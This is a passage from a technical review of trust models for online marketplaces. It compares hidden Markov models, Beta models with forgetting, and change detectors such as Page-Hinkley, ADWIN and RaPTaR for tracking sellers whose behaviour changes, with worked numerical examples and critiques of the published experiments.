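Oddly, this calculation adds up the probabilities of every possible sequence of past outcomes, even though the buyer knows which sequence occurred. *Towards Time-Aware Context-Aware Deep Trust Prediction in Online Social Networks* (2020), which uses the model as a baseline, gives the same formula. The prediction depends on the features and the fitted model, so past outcomes affect it only through the matrices A and B and, in Liu and Datta's experiments, through one feature, the seller's reputation at the time of the sale.

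Suppose that 95% of successes are followed by another success and 80% of failures by another failure. Suppose also that half of failed sales involve an expensive item, compared with 20% of successful ones. After a long series of cheap sales, the formula gives the next cheap sale a 0.94 chance of success.

Suppose the buyer knows the last of those sales failed. Under the same assumptions, the weight for another failure is 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the weight for a success is 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the chance of success is 0.16/0.56 ≈ 0.29. Liu and Datta's formula still gives 0.94, and would even after ten failures in a row if the buyer didn't recalculate the matrices. The reputation feature would hardly help at first, because one failure after a hundred sales lowers the fraction of successes by only about 0.01.

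If the last outcome was i, the probability of outcome j at the next sale is proportional to A(i, j) × B(j, f). The buyer needs the forward algorithm only for recent sales that nobody has rated yet, perhaps because the parcels are still on their way.

### The Allegro experiments

Liu and Datta tested the model on data from the auction site Allegro. The data cover 10,000 sellers, 10,000 buyers, over 200,000 transactions and at least 1.7 million comments. They selected 150 sellers with more than 100 past transactions and counted a transaction as successful if its feedback was positive. The features were the seller's reputation, the number of items the seller had already sold, and the difference between the item's price and the average price in its category. They used the category only to select the relevant transactions.

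Liu and Datta fitted the model to at least the first half of each seller's record and predicted the next outcome. They compared it with an HMM that used only outcomes, measuring how often each model missed a failure and how often it wrongly predicted one. The model with context did better on both measures, and both models improved with more data. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't give them in the text, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

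The comparison also leaves out an obvious baseline, a method that uses the features but ignores the order of sales. Liu, Tredan and Datta (2011) had already tested such methods on Allegro data in *A generic trust framework for large-scale open systems using machine learning*. Without this baseline, the comparison cannot rule out that the HMM's improvement comes entirely from the features and that following the seller's behaviour over time adds nothing.

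Liu and Datta also tested both models on the three artificial sellers described earlier. One cheated once after every 8 to 12 honest transactions, one turned dishonest halfway through, and one behaved randomly. The model with context did better against all three. More training data clearly helped with the first two but only a little with the random one.

These simulations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Liu and Datta created each bad transaction by taking a randomly selected one, with its features, from the real data. The reputation and number of items sold would then be those of the real seller, not the artificial one. If bad transactions on Allegro come mostly from sellers with lower reputations, the features would reveal each fraud even though the artificial seller's own reputation was excellent. The experiment shows that good and bad transactions on the site look different,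 but not that a seller's listings change when the seller turns dishonest.

When the seller turned dishonest halfway through, neither model caught the first several frauds, although the model that used context began to catch them sooner. A delay like this is hard to avoid when a model learns only from one seller's record. If every sale has succeeded, the entropy is zero, so every feature has zero information gain. The estimated chance that a success is followed by a failure is also zero. The buyer can't learn from this record what the seller's frauds look like until the seller has committed one.

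### Adding recent changes and past ratings

Zheng, Wang and Orgun (2013), in *Modeling the dynamic trust of online service providers using HMM*, include what they call dynamic features, such as recent changes to a seller's profile or prices. These may reveal a change of owner before any sale has gone wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new owner has just taken over an account, and that new bank details are twenty times as likely after a takeover as otherwise. Seeing new bank details then raises the probability of a takeover to 29%.

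Zheng and her co-authors treat the rating of each past transaction as an observation, alongside its features. A recent failure can then affect the next prediction directly, which Liu and Datta's formula doesn't allow. Zheng and her co-authors report significantly better accuracy than earlier probabilistic methods when behaviour changes in complex ways.

Mutual information and principal component analysis reduce the number of features. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of features that vary most, whether or not they relate to the outcome. A seller rarely changes bank details, so this feature may vary too little to be kept, even if a change in them is the best warning of fraud. Vector quantization then replaces each set of features with the closest entry in a short list of typical ones, which limits the number of possible observations for the HMM.

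### When features overlap

An HMM assumes that each observation depends only on the current state. The features of real transactions often depend on one another as well, and a model that ignores this counts the same evidence more than once.

A model can count the same evidence twice within a single sale. Suppose a failed sale is four times as likely as a successful one to involve an expensive item, and that all expensive items, and no others, go by insured post. A buyer who starts with a 5% chance of failure should raise it to 17% on seeing the price. If the model then treats the insured post as independent evidence, the probability rises to 46%, although the buyer has learned nothing new. Liu and Datta largely avoid this error by first combining the features with discriminant analysis, as Zheng and her co-authors do with vector quantization.

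Combining the features of successive sales doesn't help when those features stay the same from one sale to the next. Suppose one sale in five fails, and a low reputation is twice as common at failed sales as at successful ones. Then one third of sales made with a low reputation will fail. But a reputation that is low now was probably low at the last fifty sales too. With the switching probabilities used earlier, Liu and Datta's formula counts each of those sales as new evidence and gives a 77% chance of failure. Using the known outcomes would reduce the error, because the formula would then include only the features of the coming sale.

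A model can also use the features as inputs without modelling their probabilities. Kokkodis's *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work* uses an HMM in which the features alter the probabilities of switching states and of each outcome. Because the model assumes nothing about how often a particular combination of features occurs, the features don't need to be independent. It can still miss the effect of a combination that the designer hasn't included, for example when new bank details are harmless on cheap items but a bad sign on expensive ones.

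### Too few sales of each kind

Every feature of the context divides the record into smaller pieces. A seller with 100 sales spread evenly over four product categories and five price ranges has five in each combination. Even if all five succeeded, the Beta estimate is only 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An HMM has the same difficulty. A two-state model that observes only success or failure has two outcome probabilities to estimate. Combining a good or bad rating with one of 16 typical contexts gives 32 possible observations, which raises the number of probabilities to 62, all estimated from the same 100 sales.

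Liu, Tredan and Datta propose that a buyer who meets an unknown seller should draw on their own past transactions with other sellers. The buyer divides these into successes and failures and uses discriminant analysis or a decision tree to find which features distinguish them. A buyer with too few transactions can ask others for the results of their calculations. This method also helps the buyer assess a seller who has never failed, because the buyer can learn the features of fraud from other sellers' frauds.

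*Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) describes a related method that judges strangers by stereotypes. Both methods can be unfair to honest newcomers who resemble past cheats and whose own records are too short to show that they are honest.

Adding other sellers' results to a seller's record can also hide bad performance. Suppose 90% of expensive sales on the whole site succeed, and the buyer adds this to the seller's record as ten imaginary sales, nine of them good. The seller who delivered one expensive item in five then has an estimate of 10/15, or 0.67. With only two imaginary sales at the same rate, the estimate is 0.40. The right number of imaginary sales depends on how much sellers differ. If most are reliable and a few are frauds, the site's average is a poor guide to a seller who has already failed four times.

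Kokkodis's study gives some idea of how much context helps when individual records are short. It covers 58,459 tasks on an online labour market, where the median worker had completed only five. The context is the set of skills a job requires. This matters because good reviews for proofreading are weak evidence of someone's programming ability. Kokkodis placed the skills on a few dimensions, based on which ones employers request together, and fitted a hidden Markov model for each dimension to all the workers' records at once. With ten dimensions, the predictions ranked workers about 17% better than with one, measured by rank correlation.

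The HMM also ranked workers better than the alternatives did, including a neural network for sequences, which Kokkodis suspects needed longer records. But all the methods explained very little of the variation in performance. The existing reputation score accounted for 1.0% of it, a linear regression for 2.6% and the full HMM for 3.2%. By this measure, the linear regression achieved most of the HMM's improvement over the existing score without using hidden states. Employers on the site give overly positive ratings, which may partly explain why the percentages are so low.

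### Features that a seller can manipulate

Liu, Tredan and Datta point out that a seller can lie about personal details such as age or location, but can't as easily fake the number of past sales or bidders, because the site keeps those records. They also argue that a cheat can't easily tell which features to change without knowing which past transactions a buyer is learning from. That may be true when the buyer has unusual experience, but it is less convincing on a large public site, where most buyers will have learned similar things.

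A feature can also be accurate and still easy to manipulate. Buyers can see the price of a camera, but the seller sets it. The number of past sales may be correct even if accomplices bought most of the items. Liao, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that fake reviews, collusion and AI-generated content are becoming easier to produce, so a feature such as the number of comments on an item is probably less useful now than when Liu and Datta listed it.

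Suppose buyers keep separate records for items below and above $100, and deal with a seller only if their trust estimate for that price range is at least 0.7. A seller with 95 good sales of cheap items starts cheating on items priced at $99. Under the ordinary Beta model, he can cheat 41 times and take $4,059 before buyers refuse to deal with him. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, he can cheat three times and take $297. Separate records prevent him from using his cheap sales to commit a single $1,000 fraud, but buyers still need forgetting, or something like it, to notice quickly when he starts cheating on cheap items.

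Cheats can also adapt to what buyers have learned. If buyers become suspicious of anyone who has sold only phone cases and then lists a camera, a cheat has a reason to sell a few cameras honestly first, and he makes a profit on them. A good record with expensive items will then be weaker evidence of honesty than it was when buyers fitted their models.

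## Should the model be retrained on a schedule, after a failure, or when a change is detected?

When sellers stop behaving as a fitted model predicts, a buyer can filter or retrain. Filtering updates the belief about each seller's current state while keeping the model's parameters fixed. Retraining estimates the parameters again. In the hidden Markov model (HMM) of ElSalamouny and colleagues, the forward algorithm does the filtering and Baum-Welch does the retraining.

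Filtering is enough if the seller moves between behaviours that the model already includes. In the example with success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, one failure after a long run of successes lowers the trust estimate from 0.86 to 0.38 without any refitting. But if the seller's success rate settles at 0.60, which matches neither state, the estimate will keep swinging between about 0.16 and 0.86, however many sales the buyer sees. Only retraining can give the model a state with the right success rate.

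Simpler models also separate updating from retraining. With a forgetting factor r, the weighted counts S and F change after every outcome, and retraining would mean choosing a new r. The ordinary Beta model has no parameters apart from its counts, so in effect it retrains after every sale. It still reacts late, which suggests that frequent retraining is not enough.

### How often each trigger fires

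Suppose 5% of a seller's sales fail, and the buyer's model always predicts success. Then the failure rate jumps to 50% at an unknown moment. The buyer could retrain the model after every sale, after every 50 sales, or whenever a prediction is wrong.

| When the buyer retrains | Retrainings in 1,000 sales before the change | Average number of sales from the change to the next retraining |
|---|---|---|
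| After every sale | 1,000 | 1 |
| After every 50 sales | 20 | About 25 |
| After every failure | About 50 | 2 |

While the seller's behaviour is steady, retraining after failures takes two and a half times as much computation as retraining on the schedule, but it responds much sooner to the change. Retraining also becomes more frequent as failures do. At the new failure rate, the model would be retrained about 500 times in the next 1,000 sales.

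The 50 retrainings before the change are all unnecessary, because a seller with a success rate of 0.95 fails once in twenty sales on average. The model wrongly predicted "success" for the sales that failed, but the probability behind the prediction was right. A buyer who treats every failure as a sign that the model is wrong confuses a wrong prediction with a wrong probability.

The rule also works only when a seller gets worse, because a buyer who expects a sale to fail usually doesn't make the purchase and so never finds out that the seller has improved. Player and Griffiths deal with this by having trustors sometimes choose a partner at random. In their simulations, all the methods were equally unable to detect changes when trustors never explored in this way.

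### Why the choice of data matters more

A fast trigger helps little if the buyer retrains on the whole record. After 950 successes and 50 failures, the Beta estimate is 951/1,002, or 0.949. If half of all new sales then fail, retraining after one success and one failure lowers the estimate only to 952/1,004, or 0.948, and it would take about 1,250 new sales to bring it down to 0.7. Retraining after every sale wouldn't shorten this, because the 1,000 old outcomes would still be in the data.

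A buyer who knew when the change happened could delete everything before it. The same two sales would then give an estimate of 2/4, which happens to be exactly right, but two successes would have given 0.75 and two failures 0.25. If retraining is triggered soon after a change, the buyer has to choose between plenty of outdated evidence and very little relevant evidence.

Deleting the old record after every failure would make the buyer turn away good sellers too often. If the buyer keeps only the latest failure and the sales after it, the estimate starts again at 1/3 and needs four successes to get back above 0.7. For a steady seller who fails in 5% of sales, the estimate would be below 0.7, and the buyer would turn the seller away, about 19% of the time.

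A hidden Markov model can handle a long record better than the Beta model, because it can assign the new sales to a separate state. In this example, adding one rare switch between states lowers the log-probability of the record by about 8. Each new sale then offsets 0.83 of that loss on average, because a 50% failure rate fits the new sales much better than a 5% one. After about ten new sales, the two-state model fits the record better than the one-state model, provided that Baum-Welch finds the two-state fit.

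### Where update-on-failure comes from

The idea of updating only after a mistake comes mainly from machine learning. The perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms, adjusts its weights only when it misclassifies an example. Error-based drift detectors monitor a model's error rate and signal a change only when that rate has risen too far.

Trust models mostly use other rules to decide when to retrain. In the HMM that Parhizkar and colleagues compared with their own method, Baum-Welch runs again after every interaction. Each run has little data at first, because the trustor begins with 100 interactions spread over ten trustees, or about ten outcomes for each model. Liu and Datta's model has no special rule for failures either.

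The closest equivalents in trust research change a single parameter instead of refitting a model. Salehi-Abari and White's defence against con-men raises the penalty after each offence. Wang and colleagues discount old evidence more heavily when it has predicted recent behaviour badly, but they judge its predictions over whole batches of outcomes.

Player and Griffiths mention work that detects change from errors in estimates of other agents' behaviour, but they test the outcomes themselves, because a trust estimate can be quite inaccurate and still lead the trustor to the best partner. If a buyer's estimates for all sellers are 0.2 too low, for example, the ranking is still correct and there is no urgent need to fix them. A test on outcomes also works the same way whichever trust formula the buyer uses.

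### The Page-Hinkley test

A change detector lets the buyer wait until failures have accumulated before acting. Parhizkar and colleagues add the Page-Hinkley test, a standard tool from signal processing, to the Beta model. Their one-sided version detects only declines.

Let oₜ be 1 if interaction t succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let ōₜ be the average of all outcomes up to and including t. The test keeps a running total,

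d_T = sum from t = 1 to T of (oₜ − ōₜ + δ),

where δ is a tolerance for small declines. It also records D_T, the highest value that the total has reached so far. It signals a change when

D_T − d_T > λ,

where λ is a threshold. Parhizkar and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and λ to 12.

While a trustee is steady, oₜ and ōₜ are equal on average, so the total rises by about 0.05 per interaction. Suppose the success rate then falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the running average stayed at 0.8, the total would fall by 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.55 per interaction and reach the threshold after about 22 interactions (12/0.55).

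The real delay is longer because the running average includes the new failures and falls too. With n earlier interactions, the total falls at the kth new one by

0.6n/(n + k) − 0.05.

Adding up these amounts gives the following delays, assuming that outcomes arrive at exactly the expected rates.

| Interactions before the change | Interactions needed to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 10 | Never detected |
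| 20 | 48 |
| 50 | 29 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 23 |

The test can miss a change in a trustee with a short record, whereas the Beta model reacts most slowly to trustees with long records. With fewer than about 14 earlier interactions, the running average catches up with the new behaviour before the difference reaches the threshold of 12. An unlucky run of failures could still trigger the signal, but a trustor shouldn't rely on that.

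Smaller declines are much harder to detect. After 100 interactions at 0.8, a fall to 0.6 takes about 200 more interactions to register. A fall of less than 0.05 would never register on average, because of the tolerance.

### False alarms against detection delay

With a lower threshold, the test detects a real change sooner but is more likely to report a change in a steady trustee. The next table shows both effects for a trustor whose running average is already accurate. The false-alarm figures are for a trustee whose success rate is always 0.8.

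| Threshold λ | Interactions needed to detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 | Average number of interactions before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 650 |
| 8 | 15 | 4,100 |
| 12 | 22 | 41,000 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 12 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than sixty times rarer. The running average is unreliable early in a record, so false alarms would be more common there than the table suggests. A threshold of 12 may therefore be less cautious than it seems for simulations that end after 500 successful interactions. Parhizkar and colleagues tuned the threshold on one of their five types of behaviour and then used it for all of them.

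The best threshold also depends on the trustee's usual success rate. For the seller whose failure rate jumps from 5% to 50%, a threshold of 3 would give a false alarm about once in 1,500 sales while the rate is steady, and would detect the jump after about eight sales. Retraining after every failure detects the jump after two sales, but the threshold avoids nearly all of the 50 unnecessary retrainings per 1,000 sales that this method causes.

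A seller who knows the rule can exploit the delay. After a long perfect record, each fraud lowers the total by about 0.95, so he can cheat 13 times in a row before the test flags him. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a required estimate of 0.7, buyers would refuse him after three frauds. He can also lower his success rate gradually by keeping it 0.05 below his own running average. Starting from a rate of 0.80 after 100 sales, he could reach about 0.64 by the thousandth sale without the total ever falling on average.

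### What happens to a flagged trustee

A signal from the Page-Hinkley test could trigger retraining. The time when the total peaked is a natural estimate of when the decline began, so the trustor could delete all earlier outcomes and fit the model to the rest. Parhizkar and colleagues instead drop the flagged trustee. Their trustor picks the unflagged trustee with the highest Beta estimate, and takes flagged ones back only if it has flagged all the trustees, which never happened in their experiments.

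This is reasonable for a buyer with many good sellers to choose from, who can switch to another at the same price without knowing exactly how bad the first has become. But a trustee that has one bad spell, perhaps because of a faulty device, does not regain this trustor's business even after the fault is fixed.

Parhizkar and colleagues also point out that the trustors worst affected would be those whose best trustee gets worse but is still better than all the others. Suppose one seller's success rate falls from 90% to 60% while the other sellers succeed in 30% of sales. A buyer who drops that seller halves their chance of a successful sale. Parhizkar and colleagues suggest keeping a flagged trustee unless another with a similar estimate is available, but they had not tested this.

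The trustor may also stop dealing with a declining trustee before the test is finished. If the trustee's Beta estimate falls below a competitor's after ten failures, the trustor switches to the competitor and collects no more evidence about the first trustee. The total then stops changing, and the trustor may return to the first trustee if the competitor does badly.

### Keeping only the outcomes that still fit

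A detector can instead select which part of the record to keep. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) lets the window of outcomes grow while behaviour seems steady. After each new outcome, it compares the average before and after every possible split in the window. If the two averages differ too much at any split, it deletes the older part.

In *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment* (2018), Player and Griffiths combine scheduled retraining with change detection. Their model judges agents by their visible features, using a decision tree to sort them into groups called stereotypes. The trustor rebuilds the tree after a fixed number of interactions, and also whenever ADWIN, which keeps a separate window for each group, detects a change in one of them. When a change is detected, the trustor first removes the outdated outcomes of that group's members, then rebuilds the tree from the remaining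 data.

For a window of n outcomes split into parts of length n₀ and n₁, ADWIN signals a change if the averages differ by more than

√[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ÷ 2].

In this formula, δ sets how readily the test signals a change and is not a tolerance. Player and Griffiths use 0.2. After 100 outcomes at a success rate of 0.8, ADWIN needs about 12 new ones to detect a fall to 0.2. Detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 1,100 new outcomes, even with 1,000 before the fall. With only 100 before it, ADWIN would never detect it. Player and Griffiths acknowledge that the trustor keeps using outcomes that no longer represent the agent until ADWIN signals a change.

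Pooling a group's outcomes can shorten the wait. If a buyer deals once a week with each of ten sellers who share an unreliable warehouse, the 12 outcomes arrive in little more than a week, rather than the 12 weeks needed with one seller. But the tree often failed to separate the true groups in these experiments. If only one of five sellers in a group falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the group's average falls to 0.68, a change that is much harder to see.

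### RaPTaR and the memory of earlier behaviour

RaPTaR (Reacting and Predicting in Trust and Reputation) is the later method from Player and Griffiths' 2020 paper. It also monitors groups of agents, but assumes that the trustor already knows which group each agent belongs to and that all members of a group change together. It uses a different test from their earlier design and handles deleted outcomes differently.

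The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions instead of averages. For every possible value, it compares the share of older outcomes at or below that value with the share of newer ones, then finds the largest gap. This suits outcomes graded from 0 to 1, as in Player and Griffiths' simulations. If a seller's sales all used to score 0.5, and now half score 0 and half score 1, the test could detect the change even though the average is the same.

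If every outcome is either a success or a failure, the gap is the difference between the two success rates. Suppose the window holds 20 outcomes with a success rate of 0.8, and new outcomes have a success rate of 0.2, a gap of 0.6. At the 5% significance level, the usual formula requires a gap of about 0.68 with five new outcomes and just under 0.60 with seven, so it would take about seven interactions to detect the change.

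RaPTaR tries the most recent split first and works backwards. During a gradual decline, several neighbouring splits may look like the point of change, and starting from the recent end keeps the freshest data. The newer part must contain at least three outcomes.

A window of 50 outcomes has more than 40 splits to test after each interaction, and each test could raise a false alarm. ADWIN's formula allows for this by becoming stricter as the window grows, but RaPTaR applies the same significance level α to every split. Player and Griffiths tried values of α from 0.05 to 0.8 and found no significant difference in the results, which they present as an advantage because the trustor doesn't have to tune α. But at α = 0.8 the test detects a change between almost any two samples, so RaPTaR probably behaves much like a model with a short window.

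After deleting the older outcomes, RaPTaR stores their average as a known behaviour. If the average is within 0.1 of one it has stored before, it treats the two as the same behaviour. It also records how long each behaviour lasted and which one came next. It uses these records to estimate how likely each known behaviour is to be active now, then averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

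Suppose a group of sellers has alternated between success rates of 0.9 and 0.4, and the good spells lasted 48, 50 and 52 days. Fifty days into the next good spell, RaPTaR might estimate a 70% chance of a switch. The expected success rate is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, even though no sale has failed yet. None of the other detectors can predict a change in this way.

But this forecast enters the Beta model only as a starting value, in place of the usual 0.5. With a starting value of a, s successes and f failures, the estimate is

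(s + 2a)/(s + f + 2).

The estimate is 0.55 for a seller with no record, but 46.1/52, or 0.89, for one with 45 good sales and five bad ones in the current spell, so the buyer gets almost no warning about the second seller. The forecast is therefore most useful for group members the buyer hardly knows, or just after RaPTaR has deleted most of the record. It can also mislead when behaviour doesn't repeat. Player and Griffiths report that RaPTaR did less well in that case, and suggest giving the forecast less weight when it has been wrong.

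### When retraining is expensive

Retraining most of these models takes very little computation, since a Beta model needs only a few additions. The computation matters more on a site that fits a large model to millions of sales. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision to retrain as a trade-off that depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future.

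A simple version of this trade-off gives the best schedule. Let c be the cost of one retraining, q the chance of a change at each sale, and h the extra loss on each sale while the model is out of date. With a retraining every N sales, the cost per sale is c/N for retraining plus qhN/2 for mistakes, because a change waits N/2 sales on average for the next retraining. The total is lowest at

N = √(2c/qh).

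If retraining costs $1, a change happens once in 1,000 sales and an outdated model loses $5 per sale, the best interval between retrainings is 20 sales. If changes are ten times rarer, it is 63 sales. This assumes that one retraining corrects the model, which is too optimistic when the retraining comes only a few sales after the change.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with two kinds of trigger when the number of retrainings is limited. The main experiment used streams of 10,000 artificial examples with a change in the middle, and allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One trigger fired when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, and the other fired when the ADWIN algorithm detected a change. The paper studies classifiers in general, but the same choice arises for trust models.

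When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, retraining on a schedule worked best after both sudden and gradual changes. After a sudden change, the model's predictions were right 70% of the time with the schedule, about 62% with the error trigger and about 61% with ADWIN. The triggers did slightly better when the old and new patterns kept alternating, but that difference could have been due to chance.

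The error trigger often used up its retrainings before the change happened. When retraining was quick, it fired 11.7 times on average before the change and never after it. Much of this was because the 27% threshold was close to the model's normal error rate of about 24%. Over 200 predictions, the error rate would exceed 27% about one time in seven by chance. A higher threshold would have wasted fewer retrainings but reacted later. ADWIN, by contrast, left most of its retrainings unused during gradual changes.

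Dasari also included the time needed to train and install a new model, during which no other retraining could begin. Scheduled retraining was due every 500 steps, but the delay was 520 steps, so every second retraining was skipped. Oddly, the delay raised the error trigger's accuracy after a sudden change from 49% to 72%, because fewer retrainings were wasted early on.

All these differences nearly vanished when the model also made a small adjustment after every example. No retraining policy was then meaningfully better than never retraining. This supports models that update their estimates continuously, such as those with a forgetting factor, but not the ordinary Beta model, whose adjustments after each outcome shrink as the record grows.

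The comparison assumes that the right answer is known immediately after each prediction. A buyer may wait a week for a parcel, which would delay both error triggers and continuous updates. Rare failures are another difficulty. While choosing data for the study, Dasari tried ADWIN on card transactions of which 3.5% were fraudulent, and false alarms used up every retraining in 51 of 54 settings. Many sellers' records have a similarly low failure rate.

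Some methods described as periodic don't have a schedule. *Enhancing Graph Clustering in Dynamic Networks with Distributed Online Life-Long Learning* (Ramamoorthy, Vaidyanathan and Sundaram, 2025) proposes a "periodic reset" for networks in which agents may collude, but its formula moves trust a fraction α of the way towards a baseline at every step. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, trust of 0.9 falls to 0.86 after one step and about 0.69 after seven. The formula reduces the influence of past evidence gradually instead of erasing it all at once, as a true reset would.

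### Learning when to switch models

A trustor can learn when to switch to a different trust model instead of retraining the one it has. *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions in Computational Trust* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2024) describes trustors that switch between two models, FIRE and CA (Create Assemblies). In FIRE, the trustor uses ratings and references to pick a trustee. In CA, the trustor announces a task, and each trustee decides from its own past results whether it can do the task.

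FIRE performs better when trustees come and go, and CA performs better when trustors do, because a newly arrived trustor has no ratings to work from. The trustor can't observe these changes across the whole population, so it calculates nine measures from what it sees nearby, such as the share of trustees that were not there in the previous round. A small neural network uses these measures to estimate the long-run benefit of each model. The trustor usually picks the model with the higher estimate, but picks at random 5% of the time, and it updates the network according to how well the interactions go. The trustor's results usually fell between those of FIRE and CA.

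One of the clues is the average gap between the performance FIRE predicted and what the trustor received. Using it is close to updating after a failure, except that the trustor learns from experience how strongly to react to a gap. But the gap reflects random variation as well as change. Performance runs from −10 to 10, and an "ordinary" trustee varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2. Even a perfect estimate of that average would be off by about 1.6 per interaction on average, compared with 0.8 for a "good" trustee, whose standard deviation is 1. In one experiment, each trustee had a 10% chance in each round of changing its average performance, by at most 1 point. A single change of that size would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary trustee's random variation, and a trustor that moved from a good trustee to an ordinary one would see the gap double although neither had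 changed.

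## Which methods do best in tests, and why do the tests disagree?

Four studies compare the main ways of tracking a changing trustee. Their designs have little in common, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Two studies from 2009 favour the hidden Markov model (HMM). One from 2020 favours RaPTaR, which deletes outcomes that no longer fit, and one from 2022 puts the Page-Hinkley change detector ahead of both.

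| Study | Trustees | Does the trustor choose among them? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSalamouny and colleagues | One, with four hidden states | No | Error in the estimated chance of success |
| Moe and colleagues | One, with a fixed list of outcomes | No | How soon the score falls |
| Player and Griffiths | 20 to 500 agents in three groups | Yes | Average outcome |
| Parhizkar and colleagues | Ten, with five patterns of change | Yes | Share of interactions that fail |

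### Tests with a single trustee

ElSalamouny and colleagues gave each method 300 outcomes from their four-state trustee and compared the method's estimate for the next interaction with the true probability. They measured the error as relative entropy and averaged it over 10,000 simulated runs for each combination of stability and forgetting factor.

When the trustee changed state more often than not, the two-state HMM had a lower error than the Beta model, whatever forgetting factor the Beta model used. The exception was a stability of 0.25, where the next state doesn't depend on the current one and both methods could reach an error of about zero. When the trustee was stable, the HMM still had a lower error than the Beta model at most forgetting factors, but the Beta model did slightly better within a certain range of factors. A trustor can't reliably find that range from the outcomes alone,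 so the HMM looks like the safer choice for anyone with 300 outcomes.

In his 2011 thesis, ElSalamouny tested the models with less data. The trustee has a stability of 0.9, and the trustor takes part in a fifth of the trustee's interactions and receives a report from one other trustor who does the same. The Beta model had the lower error after few interactions, and the HMM had the lower error after many. He advises trustors to start with the Beta model and move to the HMM once they have enough data.

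That test may have favoured the HMM because the competing model's forgetting factor was set too high. A trustor who sees only one interaction in five finds the trustee in the same state as last time about 67% of the time, compared with 90% for a trustor who sees every interaction. At 67%, the squared-error formula for this four-state system gives a best forgetting factor of about 0.3 for a long record. The thesis used 0.9, which more than doubles the squared error.

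Moe and colleagues tested both models on the same short lists of outcomes. After 20 good outcomes, the HMM's score dropped below 0.5 at the third bad outcome in a row, while the Beta model with a forgetting factor of 0.9 took six. The study didn't measure how many more false alarms the HMM's faster response causes. If a trustee's success rate stays at 0.8, three failures in a row occur about once every 155 interactions, and six in a row about once every 19,500. Other unlucky runs can also push either score below 0.5, but this will almost certainly happen more often with the HMM.

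Another of their lists has ten good outcomes, then a repeating pattern of two bad and one good. The HMM's score falls much lower, which they count in its favour. With their settings, the score ends up between about 0.01 and 0.07, equivalent to a success probability of 0.20 to 0.25. The Beta estimate stays between 0.30 and 0.37. The trustee succeeds exactly a third of the time in the repeating pattern, so the Beta model is more accurate, although the HMM gives a clearer warning to someone looking for intruders.

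The settings also matter as much as the choice of model. Moe and colleagues found that the HMM responds much like a Beta model with a forgetting factor of 0.7 if each state lasts eight time units on average and the outcomes are right 60% of the time. They chose the settings for both models by hand, so their comparison partly reflects how well they guessed those settings.

### Tests in which the trustor chooses

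The agents in Player and Griffiths's simulations act as both trustors and trustees, and share their experiences. Each belongs to one of three groups whose members change together. Outcomes vary around the group's current level with a standard deviation of 0.2. The results are averages over 1,000 rounds and 100 runs.

When all 20 agents could deal with one another, the ordinary Beta formula gave an average outcome of 0.564 with a window of 50 outcomes, 0.578 with a forgetting factor of 0.9, and up to 0.599 with RaPTaR. Player and Griffiths put RaPTaR's advantage at 2% to 5%. With each method at its best setting, their figures imply a slightly wider range, about 1.5% to 7.6%. The gain was smallest in networks where most agents had only one or two possible partners, and a better estimate is of little use to an agent that has no other partner to choose.

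They tried forgetting factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and windows of 50 and 100 outcomes, reasoning that a shorter memory would hold too little to learn from. But with the Beta formula, the shorter memory did better in nearly every network. A forgetting factor of 0.8 might have narrowed the gap. A factor of 0.9 was enough for a tie when the agents used TRAVOS, a trust model that gives more weight to witnesses whose earlier reports proved accurate. In the network of 20, both methods reached 0.621, while a forgetting factor of 0.99 gave only 0.584.

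Parhizkar and colleagues simulated one trustor and ten trustees, with no witnesses. Steady trustees had a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. Changing trustees had a good rate of 0.7 to 0.9 and a bad rate of 0.1 to 0.3. The trustor first had 100 interactions with trustees picked at random, then always picked the trustee with the highest estimate until it reached 500 successes. They tested five patterns of change, each with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the trustees following it, and ran each of the 20 combinations 100 times.

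The table shows the share of interactions that failed when 60% of the trustees were changing. For RaPTaR, the table gives the best result from three settings of its test.

| Behaviour of the changing trustees | Ordinary Beta | Forgetting (r = 0.8) | HMM | RaPTaR | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad for the rest of the run | 27.1% | 23.9% | 25.4% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| The same, but the trustees that start out best are the ones that turn bad | 58.7% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% | 52.7% |
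| Good, then bad, then good again | 19.7% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Switching at regular intervals | 24.5% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Good or bad at random each time | 23.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 23.9% |

If only statistically significant differences count, the Page-Hinkley method beat the HMM in 10 of the 20 settings and tied in the other 10. It beat RaPTaR in 18 and tied in 2. Against forgetting, it won 13, tied 6 and lost 1, although the paper's pattern-by-pattern account adds up to 12 wins and 7 ties. It lost to forgetting when 80% of the trustees turned bad and then recovered. The Page-Hinkley trustor failed in 23.7% of interactions in that setting, compared with 21.5% for forgetting, because it never went back to a trustee it had dropped.

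The ordinary Beta model did surprisingly well, given that it assumes behaviour never changes. The Page-Hinkley method beat it in nine settings and tied with it in the other eleven. If several good trustees are steady, a trustor can find one and stay with it, so how well it tracks the rest hardly matters. Ignoring change hurt results mainly when the good trustees turned bad and stayed bad.

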